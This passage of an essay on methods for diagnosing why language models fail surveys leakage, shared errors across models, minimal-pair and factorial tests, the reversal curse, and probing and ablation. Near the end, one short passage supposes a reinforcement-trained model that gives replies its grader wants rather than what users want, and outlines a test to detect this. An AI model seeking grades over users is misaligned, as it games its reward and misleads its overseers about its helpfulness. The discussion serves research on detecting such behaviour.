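Yao and colleagues made their models memorise the tests, so their results show what leakage can do but don't measure how often it happens. For an evaluator studying persistent failures, the main danger is that leakage hides them. A model could score well on a leaked set of discount problems in eight languages and still wrongly add the percentages in a new problem.

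Yao and colleagues also distinguished memorisation from understanding by replacing the wrong options in each question with the right answers to other questions. This makes the test easier for a model that understands the questions, because the new options are often irrelevant. A model that has memorised the test has learned every option as a right answer, and the contaminated models scored little better on the easier version.

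In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) trained four small open models on Arabic translations of MMLU, and English accuracy rose in all four. In Gemma 3 1B, it rose from 22% to 28%, while the share of questions the model answered the same way in English, Arabic and French rose from 27% to 85%.

A model that is right on 28% of questions and gives matching answers on 85% must give the same wrong answer in all three languages on more than half of the questions, assuming its accuracy was similar in the two tests. It may have memorised something false, or it may tend to choose the same letter whatever the question. If it always did so, it would be right about a quarter of the time on four-option questions, and its answers would match almost perfectly across languages. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that agreement can have causes other than leakage,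 and that they didn't separate agreement on right answers from agreement on wrong ones.

### Different models, same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of errors that models share. It uses the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had chosen among the wrong options at random, they would have agreed 13% and 33% of the time. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their differences from human ratings were also correlated.

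Kim and colleagues then estimated how much various similarities between models contributed to their agreement on wrong answers. On the first leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and 8 points more often if they had the same base architecture. But two models of average accuracy that shared neither still agreed about 40% of the time, so most of the agreement beyond chance had another source. The architecture figure is hard to interpret, because many open models with the same architecture are modified copies of one original and have inherited its weights and training text.

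Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after controlling for company and architecture. Most of the models they studied are now out of date, but the result gives little reason to expect newer models to make more varied mistakes.

On the second leaderboard, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 3,100 questions (22% of the total), and they gave different wrong answers to only about four of them. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models. For comparison, two Llama models, one built on the other, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong. Common web text can't plausibly produce closer agreement than that. Imitation could explain it, but the two names could also refer to nearly the same model, or the leaderboard's records could contain an error.

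For ordinary pairs, the questions explain part of the agreement. If 80% of the models that miss a question choose option B, two unrelated models that miss it will agree at least 64% of the time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair's agreement with the agreement predicted from all the other models' choices. This baseline is fairer than random choice, but it may correct for too much. If option B is tempting because every model was trained on the same mistaken web pages, the baseline removes the effect of shared training data that the researcher is trying to measure.

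Models can agree strongly on wrong answers even when there are few questions that all of them get wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote of all 15 models did worse than the best model alone. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly.

When every model gets a question wrong, there can be more than one reason. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had chosen at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular wrong answer. Across these questions, the actual share was spread fairly evenly from about 23% to 100%. Where the share was near 23%, the models seem to have been guessing, as we would expect if the training text didn't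 cover the material. Where it was near 100%, the models shared a mistake or the answer key was wrong.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that small models making rough numerical estimates erred on the same items in the same direction. An audit of the answer key flagged 5.5% of the items as possible mistakes in the key, but removing them changed the shared error by only 5.3%. Other possible causes included similar training text and features of the questions, which the study couldn't separate. Models from the same family didn't make noticeably more similar errors than other models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found much the same for models that judge other models' replies, whose errors were about as correlated between companies as within one.

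Some high correlations between models' errors come largely from how researchers define an error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. It defines an error as the predicted probability minus the outcome (0 or 1). Two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors, whatever they had read. Much of the correlation is therefore unavoidable, because the same outcome is subtracted from all three models' predictions.

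The testing procedure can also create patterns in errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that go right or wrong together, as they should if they depend on the same missing knowledge. Within one model, no such groups appeared when answers were drawn independently, but they did appear when all the questions in a run had the same random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on a single small model.

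### Four models and 300 writing systems

*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (Fukui, 2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from errors that models share. Fukui asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, all since superseded, ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems, such as whether a script runs from right to left or has a religious use. The models were right 75–82% of the time, and all four were wrong on 172 questions. Fukui concludes that the bias lies in the text all four learned from, rather than in any single model, and that this text reflects centuries of imperial history.

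If the four models had failed independently, they would have missed about five questions in common, so the 172 they all missed need an explanation. But a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so their giving the same wrong answers is not further evidence of a common cause.

Differences in difficulty explain some of the excess. The models got the religion questions wrong 48% of the time on average. If errors at that rate were independent, all four models would be wrong together on up to 16 of the 300 questions, but they were wrong together on 75.

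Mistakes in the reference data would also produce unanimous errors, and the data seem to be wrong on at least four questions. They list Arabic script and Japanese hiragana as having no diacritics, although Arabic marks short vowels with them and hiragana uses two small strokes to turn *ka* into *ga*. They also list Egyptian hieratic and demotic as not running from right to left, although scribes normally wrote them that way. Well-informed models would agree on all four answers, which the study counts as errors that every model made.

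The 75 religion questions are also debatable. The reference answer to each is no, and the models said yes. Fukui accepts that another expert could answer yes for Mongolian and Manchu, which people used extensively to copy Buddhist texts. Without the religion questions, 97 unanimous errors remain. Nearly two thirds of these concern diacritics, direction or pictographic origin, and Fukui recommends that specialists recheck those answers.

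Fukui also reports correlations of 0.85 to 0.98 between the models' error patterns, but the calculation inflates them. For each of the ten features, Fukui took the rate at which a model wrongly said yes and subtracted the rate expected from guessing according to how common the feature is. That expected rate comes from the reference data, so it is the same for every model. Suppose two unrelated models both have error rates near 15% on every feature, while the expected rates range from 5% to 90%. After the subtraction, their results will correlate almost perfectly. Fukui did the same for wrong "no" answers. Fukui also notes that the raw error rates agree less closely.

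Even if specialists confirmed most of the errors, shared training text wouldn't be the only possible explanation. Fukui says the four models differ in essentially everything except their training text. But they probably all use the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and all learned by predicting the next token. Their developers post-trained them in broadly similar ways, and some of them may have learned from text that other models wrote. In Mill's terms, the four cases have several circumstances in common.

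Fukui's account is plausible for some scripts, because outsiders wrote much of the available text about them and may have emphasized their sacred uses. Researchers could check this by searching an open corpus for descriptions of the scripts and then testing a model trained on that corpus, but Fukui did neither.

### Mistakes that people make too

If people make the same mistake as a model, the transformer can't be the only thing that produces it. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) compared 142 people with 46 models on everyday situations. In one, a bowl of soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader must choose whether the soup gets warmer or colder. Both people and models often got this wrong, though they did well when the soup was on the stove.

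People were right 71% of the time overall. Across problem types, their accuracy correlated at 0.89 with the results of Gemma 4 12B, the model that resembled them most. Human carelessness doesn't fully explain the resemblance. When Studdiford and Lupyan showed people in a second group the problems those people had missed, they tended to miss them again and even defended their answers.

Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both rely heavily on matching patterns. The training text may help explain this even if it contains no mistakes. Most sentences about soup and stoves are presumably true, and in most of them the soup gets warmer. A model that has learned this association can apply it to the wrong case. Similarly, the $55 answers could come from the training text even if a search of the corpus found nobody adding successive percentages, because people correctly add percentages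 in many other problems.

DeepSeek-R1 was right 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87%, both well above the human average, and their errors were less like people's. So stronger models don't necessarily make the mistakes that weaker models share with people.

### Separating data from architecture

When models fail together, their agreement is weaker evidence for an architectural limit than their number suggests. By the formula for correlated languages, four models whose results correlate at 0.5 provide as much information as 1.6 independent ones. If all the models are transformers trained on overlapping web text, testing more of them can't show whether the architecture or the text is responsible, just as translating the coat problem into more languages couldn't show whether the original was at fault. Even models with no training text in common might fail together on hard items, as the separately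 written programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

One way to separate the effect of training data from that of architecture is to train different architectures on the same text. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, did this with small transformer, Mamba and RWKV models, using English text. Mamba and RWKV process earlier words differently from transformers. From very early in training, the probabilities the models gave to words correlated at 0.93 or more, both within and between architectures. This favours the text over the architecture as the explanation, but only for ordinary sentences. Simple properties, such as how common a word or phrase is, explained most of the variation, and two models could agree on those and still differ on discount problems.

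The exact training text may not matter much either. Michaelov and colleagues found that models trained on a different English corpus went through similar stages of learning. Two developers could therefore share no training documents and still produce models that behave similarly.

Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, also compared transformers with Mamba models trained on the same text, using questions about obscure facts. The largest model of each kind answered 3 of 200 correctly, and both gave false answers to the same 182 questions. The transformer gave 187 false answers in total and the Mamba model 195, so about 182 would overlap by chance, and the overlap is little evidence that architecture makes no difference. Sadi and colleagues point out that both models scored too close to zero for the test to rule out a smaller effect of architecture.

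The reverse comparison keeps the architecture and changes the training data. The clearest example is from image recognition. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) found that two networks with the same architecture but different training images agreed less in their errors than two different architectures trained on the same images. The evidence for language models is less direct. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) found that chatbot-style models mislabelled many of the same documents, while RoBERTa, an older transformer that researchers train on labelled examples of the task, made different errors. RoBERTa also differs from the chatbots in design and size, so its training isn't the only possible explanation.

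Even a clean comparison of this kind can identify what makes errors similar without identifying the mechanism behind them. *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023) found that image-recognition networks could make similar mistakes even when they had learned few features in common.

An evaluator who can't train new models can still vary the problems. If a limit of the architecture prevents a model from applying one discount after another, the model should fail whatever the numbers and the product are. If the training text is responsible, the model should do better on problems that resemble ones common in that text. With an open corpus, the evaluator can count these similar problems and see how many add the percentages instead of applying them in turn.

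A failure that originates in training data can still involve a defect in shared processing. Transfer between languages seems to require shared processing, since a mistake the model learned in English can affect its Bengali answers only if the two languages share some processing.

The results of Sadi and colleagues also suggest that the effect of false text can depend on the model's architecture. They put a false statement in the prompt, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and then asked the model about it. The largest transformer repeated the falsehood in 650 of 666 cases, and the matching Mamba model in 566. These falsehoods were in the prompt, though, and falsehoods in the training data might have a different effect.

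A mistake repeated in the training data for several languages can cause the same failure in each without common processing, which transfer between languages requires. If Bengali pages contain the same mistake as English ones, the model could have learned it separately from each, and the failure would have more than one sufficient cause. Removing the mistake from the English text might then correct the English answers while the Bengali answer remains $55.

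## What is learned by changing the suspected cause?

The model would answer $55 in all eight languages whether the cause was a faulty test item, a mistake in the training text or a defect in processing shared across languages. To choose between these explanations, an evaluator can change the suspected cause and see whether the answer changes too. This counterfactual test compares two cases that differ only in the suspected cause, as in Mill's method of difference.

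In a counterfactual test, researchers look for a change that removes the failure, instead of collecting changes that leave it in place as they would when arguing from persistence. If adding the words "the reduced price" to the question makes the model answer $60, their absence was at least part of the cause. Researchers can change the input, the training or the inside of a finished model. One way to change a finished model is activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run into another.

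### Changing one phrase

The simplest test of this kind is a minimal pair, two inputs that differ in a single feature. An evaluator who suspects that the model adds successive percentages could replace "a further 25% off the reduced price" with "a further $20 off". The first discount still lowers the price to $80, and the correct final price is still $60. If the model now answers correctly, it can evidently handle two reductions in a row.

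But removing the second percentage also removed the need to work out 25% of $80, so a model that is merely bad at that calculation would improve too. A separate question about the price of an $80 coat at 25% off can check this. If the model answers both new questions correctly but still gives $55 for the original, the habit of adding percentages becomes a much better explanation.

One pair is weak evidence because a model's answers can vary between runs and between similar problems. Evaluators therefore write many pairs and can use McNemar's test to check whether the edit corrects more answers than it makes wrong.

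### Crossing two changes

In a factorial design, an evaluator tests every combination of two or more changes. Suppose a model solves discount problems in English and Bengali, and either gives only the price or writes out its steps first. The table shows two invented outcomes for Bengali.

| Accuracy | Price only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | 90% |
| Bengali, first outcome | 20% | 80% |
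| Bengali, second outcome | 20% | 25% |

The interaction measures how far the effect of one change depends on the other:

interaction = gain from writing steps in English − gain from writing steps in Bengali

In the first outcome, the difference is 60 − 60 = 0. Writing steps removes most failures in both languages, which suggests a common obstacle. In the second, the difference is 60 − 5 = 55, so something else must be causing failures in Bengali. An evaluator who started from English with the price only, and changed one thing at a time, would see 90% and 20% in both cases and couldn't tell the two outcomes apart.

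Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, found that a supposed remedy, having the model write out its reasoning before it answers, can help or harm depending on the prompt. They asked the open model Qwen3.6-27B whether strings of letters read the same backwards, with this thinking mode on or off. With no worked examples in the prompt, thinking raised accuracy from 91.9% to 95.5%. With four examples, it lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 88.6%. A researcher who had tried only one kind of prompt could have concluded that thinking helps in general, or that it harms in general. Larni and colleagues point out that thinking mode also changes the prompt template and the length of the reply, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning itself.

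### Changing the language of one part

Translating a whole problem changes every part at once. Meng and colleagues instead used questions that depend on two documents and changed the language of one document at a time. In one example, the first document identifies Shirley Temple as the actress in a film, and the second gives the government post she later held. They removed every question that their models could answer with one or both documents missing.

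Answers were scored by F1, which measures from 0 to 100 how well the words of an answer match those of the reference answer. Changing the language of the first document lowered F1 by an average of 0.83 points across four models, while changing the language of the second lowered it by 8.49. The drop from changing the second document's language ranged from 2.79 points for Gemma 3 27B to 13.43 for Aya Expanse 8B.

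Poor translation is unlikely to explain the difference between the documents, since the same model translated both. But the second document contains the answer, which the model being tested can copy if the document is in the language of the question and must translate otherwise. Changing the document's language therefore affects both reading the document and writing the answer. Meng and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 classify 2,500 of Gemma's answers and found that the main problems were factual errors and imprecise answers, which suggests that translating the answer isn't the whole explanation. However, answers in the wrong language became more common for Arabic, Chinese and Russian questions. Questions whose answers are plain numbers would better separate problems with reading from problems with writing.

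Their design also shows whether the losses interact. For English questions, Gemma scored 56.1 with both documents in English, 55.5 with only the first in another language, 48.6 with only the second in another language, and 48.2 with both in other languages. The separate losses of 0.6 and 7.5 add up to 8.1, close to the actual 7.9, so they hardly interact. For Chinese questions, Gemma scored higher with both documents in other languages (40.3) than with everything in Chinese (32.3), which is hard to explain as a difficulty in combining languages.

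In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) changed only the language of the article that the model read, keeping the question, reference answer and model's reply in English. The articles came from the online library of Jehovah's Witnesses, which is translated into many languages that other publishers neglect. On the harder open-ended questions, five models had an average word-overlap score of 0.456 out of 1 with English articles, and scored 0.078 (about 17%) lower with articles in 16 other languages.

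Some of this gap may come from the scoring. A model that reads the English article can reuse its words, which are likely to be in the reference answer. A model that reads the article in Fon or Aymara has to choose its own English words, and loses points if they differ from the reference. This would help to explain why the score was already 0.061 lower in Portuguese, a language with plenty of training text, and why the gap was largest on questions about literal details. Still, when people compared pairs of answers, they preferred the one based on the better-resourced language in 61.6% of the 138 cases where they chose one, so part of the loss is probably real.

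da Silva and Eicher also tested whether the models were getting lost in long foreign articles. For 40 articles, they supplied only the relevant paragraphs, and the gap did not shrink.

### Doing part of the work for the model

These two studies measure gaps between languages. A failure that occurs in every language needs a different edit, such as giving the model an intermediate result. An evaluator could add to the coat problem that the price after the first discount is $80. If the model then answers $60 in all eight languages, its difficulty lay in reaching $80 or in recognising that the second discount applies to that price.

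Meng and colleagues tested Gemma on questions it had got wrong although it could answer both component questions. When they asked the component questions in order and then the full question, the average F1 rose from 7.2 to 39.8. Telling the model to think step by step helped less. This means Gemma often had the information it needed but failed to combine it without guidance.

To separate failures of reading from failures of reasoning, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave models tests that psychologists developed for people. In one, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and must avoid boxes that can't contain one. The models could consult a record of all earlier moves. The researchers counted choosing a box that didn't exist as a grounding failure, or a basic failure of reading, and reopening a box already found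 empty as a cognitive failure.

When the strongest models saw the boxes as images, most of their errors were labelled cognitive. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that models have trouble manipulating information they already have. But when the researchers added a text description to the images, GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 out of 1. The text didn't change the rules or the reasoning that the game requires, so GPT-5 could evidently do that reasoning. A model may reopen an empty box because it hasn't recognised from the picture that the box is empty. In this case, the counterfactual test suggests that the problem is reading the images, although the error labels suggest that it is reasoning.

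Eleven people did about equally well with text and images, so the images weren't simply harder. The comparison is harder to interpret for another test in the battery, which asks for the missing piece of a pattern, because its text and image versions contained different puzzles. People got 43–44% of the text puzzles right but 81% of the image ones. Hints about the possible patterns didn't significantly help the models on these puzzles, and Haznitrama and colleagues infer that the problem is the abstract reasoning itself. This inference again relies on the failure persisting, but it could also have persisted because the hints were poor or the models had misread the puzzles.

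### The reversal curse

To test an explanation that involves training, researchers need to know what a model has learned, and they can know this if they train it on invented facts. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained older models on facts about people who don't exist, such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, always with the name and description in the same order. After training on facts with the description first, the largest GPT-3 model supplied the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name had come first in training, the model supplied the description 50.0% of the time and the name 0.0% of the time, and it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

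The failure persisted through everything Berglund and colleagues tried. It appeared with ten new prompts per fact, in four sizes of GPT-3, in a Llama model, with various training settings and with a much larger dataset. Adding other facts in both orders, so that the models could learn that such statements are reversible, didn't help either.

One counterfactual test put the statement "A is B" in the prompt, and the models could then infer "B is A". Their persistent failure therefore came from how they learned facts from training, rather than from an inability to grasp that one statement implies the other. Testing more prompts or model sizes would not have shown this.

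Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It could name a parent for 79% of them, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence because outsiders don't know how often GPT-4's training text mentioned the celebrity before the parent, or the parent before the celebrity.

The likely mechanism is next-token prediction. Models of this kind learn to assign a probability to a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given only the tokens before it:

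Pr(text) = Pr(token 1) × Pr(token 2 | token 1) × Pr(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that training on "A is B" directly reinforces predicting B from A, but not predicting A from B.

If the training objective causes the failure, a different objective should remove it. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on reversed facts for GLM, a model that learned partly by filling gaps in text, and 0% for Llama. GLM and Llama differ in many other ways, so the better evidence is that a modified training method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

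But researchers can remove the failure without giving up next-token prediction. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) changes only the training data and reports success even in a single-layer transformer.

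The failure therefore seems to need both a one-directional objective and text that gives the model too little practice in the other direction. Changing either can remove it, whereas in a case of overdetermination, removing only one cause has no effect. When causes work only in combination, several remedies will succeed, and the success of one doesn't show that the others address the wrong cause.

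Leading models of 2025 still showed a weaker form of the failure. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) took facts from Wikipedia and first checked whether a model could reproduce each one in its original context. Of the facts it could reproduce, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when the question followed the original order and 74% when it reversed the order. With thinking enabled, this gap fell from about 9 points to 2.

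In multiple-choice questions, the reverse order was no harder for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the association in both directions but failed to recall it. Alternatively, multiple choice may remove the need to reverse the fact. If Oasis is among the options for "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?", a model can recall where Oasis first played, which is the original order. Thinking could also remove that need if the model lists candidates and checks them in turn.

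### When a remedy works but the cause remains

A remedy can also produce the right answers without producing the ability that seemed to be missing. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained small models to restore hidden words from the words on both sides. Trained this way, BERT, an older model designed for such training, correctly answered 86.4% of reversed questions about invented celebrities, while Gemma 3 4B, with ordinary next-token training, answered almost none.

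They then ran an ablation, removing one part of the training to see what changed. They hid words as before but never the name that came first in the fact, so the models never had to predict it. Accuracy on reversed questions fell to 0% on all three datasets where they could run this test. The models had learned to answer in reverse only if their training had included predicting the first item from the second.

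Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the models' activations for a fact and for its reverse, and found that they remained far apart. Given the difference between two activations, a linear classifier often couldn't tell whether they came from a fact and its reverse or from two different facts. This suggests that the models stored two separate entries instead of one fact they could use in both directions. The entries may still be linked in a nonlinear way that the classifier couldn't detect. If they aren't, a fact that the same model later learns by ordinary next-token training may be as hard to reverse as before.

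### Counting letters

Language models were long known for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that models receive tokens instead of letters, but the failure alone can't confirm it. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), small open models counted letters at close to the 33% accuracy of random guessing, and the Gemma and Qwen models mostly gave one fixed answer, typically 1. A model that answers 1 for nearly every word will fail in much the same way however the words are tokenized.

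Tokenizers differ between models, so comparing models is one way to test whether tokenization causes the failures. According to *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026), Claude's tokenizer divides "antidisestablishmentarianism" into nine tokens, while Gemini's and Grok's divide it into five. If tokenization is the cause, models with different tokenizers should tend to fail on different words.

Larni and colleagues gave eight open models English words and random strings of the same lengths, and asked the models to count all the characters, among other tasks. If models fail because a string is unfamiliar, English words should be easier. If they fail because tokens hide the letters, random strings should be easier, since tokenizers cut them into smaller pieces (1.9 characters per token on average, compared with 3.2 for English). Across all tasks and settings, 25 of 197 comparisons showed a significant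 difference, and random strings were easier in 23 of those.

This is good evidence against unfamiliarity as the main problem. Larni and colleagues also report that, with thinking off, accuracy in counting characters fell from 97.7% for English words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. That result is harder to interpret because words with more tokens are usually longer, and characters in longer words are harder to count regardless of tokenization. One-token words should obscure their letters the most, yet the models got almost all of them right, perhaps because such words are common and the models had learned their spelling.

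Random strings were also easier at every number of tokens, but this comparison has the same weakness, because at the average rates three tokens contain about 9.5 characters of English and only 5.7 of a random string. A cleaner test would keep the word and change only the tokens, for example by putting spaces between the letters. Comparing models that differ only in their tokenizers, such as those Meister and colleagues trained, would be better still.

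Current results suggest that the tokenizer makes counting harder but not impossible. With four worked examples, the Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion weights counted characters correctly 69.8% of the time, and the one with 27 billion did so 95.8% of the time. If the two use the same tokenizer, as models in one family usually do, the tokenizer alone can't cause the smaller model's errors. Larni and colleagues gave open models of up to 32 billion weights the harder task of finding the characters between two numbered positions in a long text, and the best model was right 6.75% of the time.

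A model's success on a well-known test question is poor evidence that developers have removed the cause of the failure. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) found that by November 2025 leading models could count the r's in "strawberry" but could still fail on a misspelling with an extra r or on a made-up word. It also presents signs that developers had trained recent models on the question itself. These were a few selected examples from models that have since been replaced, but they show why evaluators should test a remedy on words that aren't already well-known test questions.

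### Building models to test one idea

Researchers have the most control when they train a model from scratch and choose everything it learns. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) did this in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* to find out when knowledge passes from one language to another. Their small models learned arithmetic in two artificial languages with no tokens in common. The arithmetic used the numbers 0 to 112 and wrapped around like the hours on a clock.

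Addition alone doesn't reveal which number in one language corresponds to which number in the other. Someone could multiply every number in a sum by k and shift it by d, and the sum would remain true as long as the answer shifts twice as far:

(ka + d) + (kb + d) = k(a + b) + 2d

With 113 numbers, there are 112 × 113 = 12,656 ways to relabel one language without making any sum false. Subtraction identifies zero, because any number minus itself gives zero under every relabelling. A task of choosing the larger of two numbers fixes their order as well, and combining it with addition leaves only one possible match.

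Riemenschneider and Frank trained 20 models on each combination of tasks. They then taught each model in one language to recognise when the result of a calculation was 0, and tested it in the other language. They ran a separate test for results of 1. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| What the model had learned in both languages | Recognises 0 in the other language | Recognises 1 in the other language |
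|---|---|---|
| Addition | 49.4% | 49.2% |
| Addition, taught as two separate tasks | 49.0% | 54.5% |
| Addition and subtraction | 80.8% | 52.1% |
| Addition and the larger of two numbers | 77.8% | 77.2% |

The second row is a control showing that a second task doesn't help by itself, so the improvement in the last two rows must come from the information the added task gives about the numbers. In every condition, the model used largely the same part of its activations for both languages, so shared processing was not enough for knowledge to transfer. Even if a model processes English and Bengali discounts in the same way, a mistake it learned from English text might not affect its Bengali answers.

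These models had one layer and were trained only on arithmetic. Real multilingual models also learn from translated documents and from names and words that languages share, which can help them match meanings. The experiment shows that relationships between numbers can be enough to link two languages, but not how much they contribute in a large model.

Training can also separate explanations that predict the same behaviour in every ordinary test. A model trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards replies that a grader accepts, might give helpful replies because they serve its users or because they earn high grades. As long as users and graders prefer the same replies, testing the model in more languages or with more prompts won't show which explanation is right.

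Researchers could train the model to believe that its grader wants one thing and its users want another, so that the two explanations predict different replies. If the model then gave the reply it believed the grader wanted, that would be evidence that it seeks high grades. Repeating the test on versions from successive stages of reinforcement learning would show whether the tendency grew.

However, later versions might side with the grader more often only because they learned the new beliefs more thoroughly from the added training. The researchers could check this by asking each version what its grader and its users want before comparing how often the versions side with the grader.

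## What is learned by intervening inside the model?

With an open model, researchers can also examine and change the activations, the numbers it computes between reading the coat problem and answering $55. They have four main methods, and each supports a different kind of conclusion.

| Method | What researchers do | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | Train a simple classifier to read something from the activations | Presence: the activations contain the information |
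| Ablation | Remove or neutralise a part and run the model again | Necessity: the model needed that part for these inputs |
| Activation patching | Copy activations from one run into another | Sufficiency: the copied activations are enough to change the answer |
| Attribution graph | Estimate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer | A proposed path, which needs testing by the other methods |

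All four require access to a model's weights, so most of the evidence comes from small open models.

### Reading the activations

To find out whether a model has worked out the $80 price, a researcher could run it on thousands of discount problems and save the activations at one layer, usually at the last token of the prompt. The researcher then trains a linear probe, which multiplies each of the numbers h₁, h₂ and so on by a weight and adds up the results:

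score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

If the score predicts the intermediate price on new problems, that layer contains information about the price. The weights also define a direction in activation space that researchers can use in later experiments.

Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, probed four small models for problem difficulty. They used about 4,000 competition mathematics problems, scored by how often people solve them and translated by GPT-5.1 into 20 other languages. They trained each probe in one language and tested it in all 21. In Llama 3.1 8B, using the best layer for each test, predicted difficulty correlated with actual difficulty at 0.82 on average in the training language and 0.78 in the others. The best layer was around the 30th of 32 for the training language and around the 16th for transfer to other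 languages.

The middle layers therefore seem to have a direction for difficulty that is much the same in all these languages, but the model may not use it. The probe might also be tracking something that tends to accompany difficulty, such as problem length. Civelli and colleagues acknowledge that probing can't establish that the direction has a causal role, and the causal evidence they cite is only for English.

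A probe's accuracy also needs to be compared with that of a simpler classifier. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) asked models whether two names, such as a birth name and a pseudonym, belong to the same person. With questions in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B recognised 35.1% of matching pairs in Latin letters but only 8.5% of the same pairs in Devanagari, the script normally used for Marathi. A probe trained on activations from the Latin pairs scored 92.5% on the Devanagari ones (the average of its accuracy on matching and non-matching pairs). This score doesn't establish that the model has knowledge missing from its answers, because a classifier given only five properties of the strings, such as how many characters they share, scored 93.3%. When the researchers made the non-matching names more alike, the probe scored 90.8% and the string classifier 79.6%. So the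 activations contain more information than those five properties, though perhaps not knowledge of who the people are.

Gopal and colleagues then tested how much of this information reached the model's output by adding the same constant to its numerical preference for "yes" over "no" on every pair. This raised the model's balanced accuracy from 52.5% to 87.9%, close to the 93.3% of their best probe. The model had largely separated the matching names from the others but answered "yes" far too rarely. When a probe does much better than the model's own answers, as in the number comparisons by Yuchi and colleagues, a simple bias in answering may explain the difference and is worth checking for.

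The logit lens is a way to interpret activations without training a probe. It applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations, which gives the words the model would be most likely to output if it stopped there. That step was built for the last layer's activations, so its results for earlier layers can be misleading.

### Removing a part

Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. In an ablation, researchers neutralise one of these parts, or a single direction in the activations, and run the rest of the model as usual.

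Researchers who remove an activation have to put another value in its place. Suppose one number in the activations usually lies between 8 and 12 and is 11 for the coat problem. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which later layers may never have received, so the model could fail just because the value is unusual. Mean ablation sets it to the average, 10, which keeps the usual level and removes what was particular to this problem. Resampled ablation uses the value from another problem chosen at random, perhaps 8.5. This is realistic but brings in information about the other problem, so researchers repeat the test with many replacements.

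If ablating a part of the model changes its answer from the wrong $55 to the correct $60, that part was necessary for the error. If the answer becomes nonsense, the ablation may only have damaged the model.

In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) ablated a direction that separates Chinese from English in the activations of Qwen 3.5-2B, setting each activation's position along it to the average. Normally, 89% of the characters the model wrote in response to Chinese prompts were Chinese. Ablating the direction in an early or middle layer did not change this share, but ablating it in the last of the 24 layers lowered the share to 17.6%, and the model wrote mostly in English.

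Adding the direction at earlier layers still affected the output. At layer 18, it made the model answer English prompts almost entirely in Chinese (99.4%), compared with only 2.7% for a random direction of the same size. Pushing towards English in the middle layers also changed the language. The direction was therefore enough to change the language in those layers, but it wasn't necessary there. One possible reason is that later layers can recover the language from other information, though Srivastav didn't test this.

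Compensation of this kind is the main reason an ablation that changes nothing is hard to interpret. Suppose two attention heads each pass on the sum of the two percentages, and either is enough to produce $55. If researchers ablate them one at a time, the remaining head still produces the error, and they may conclude that neither matters. The error is overdetermined inside the model and, as with faults in the test, researchers can detect this only by removing both causes at once.

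### Copying activations from a successful run

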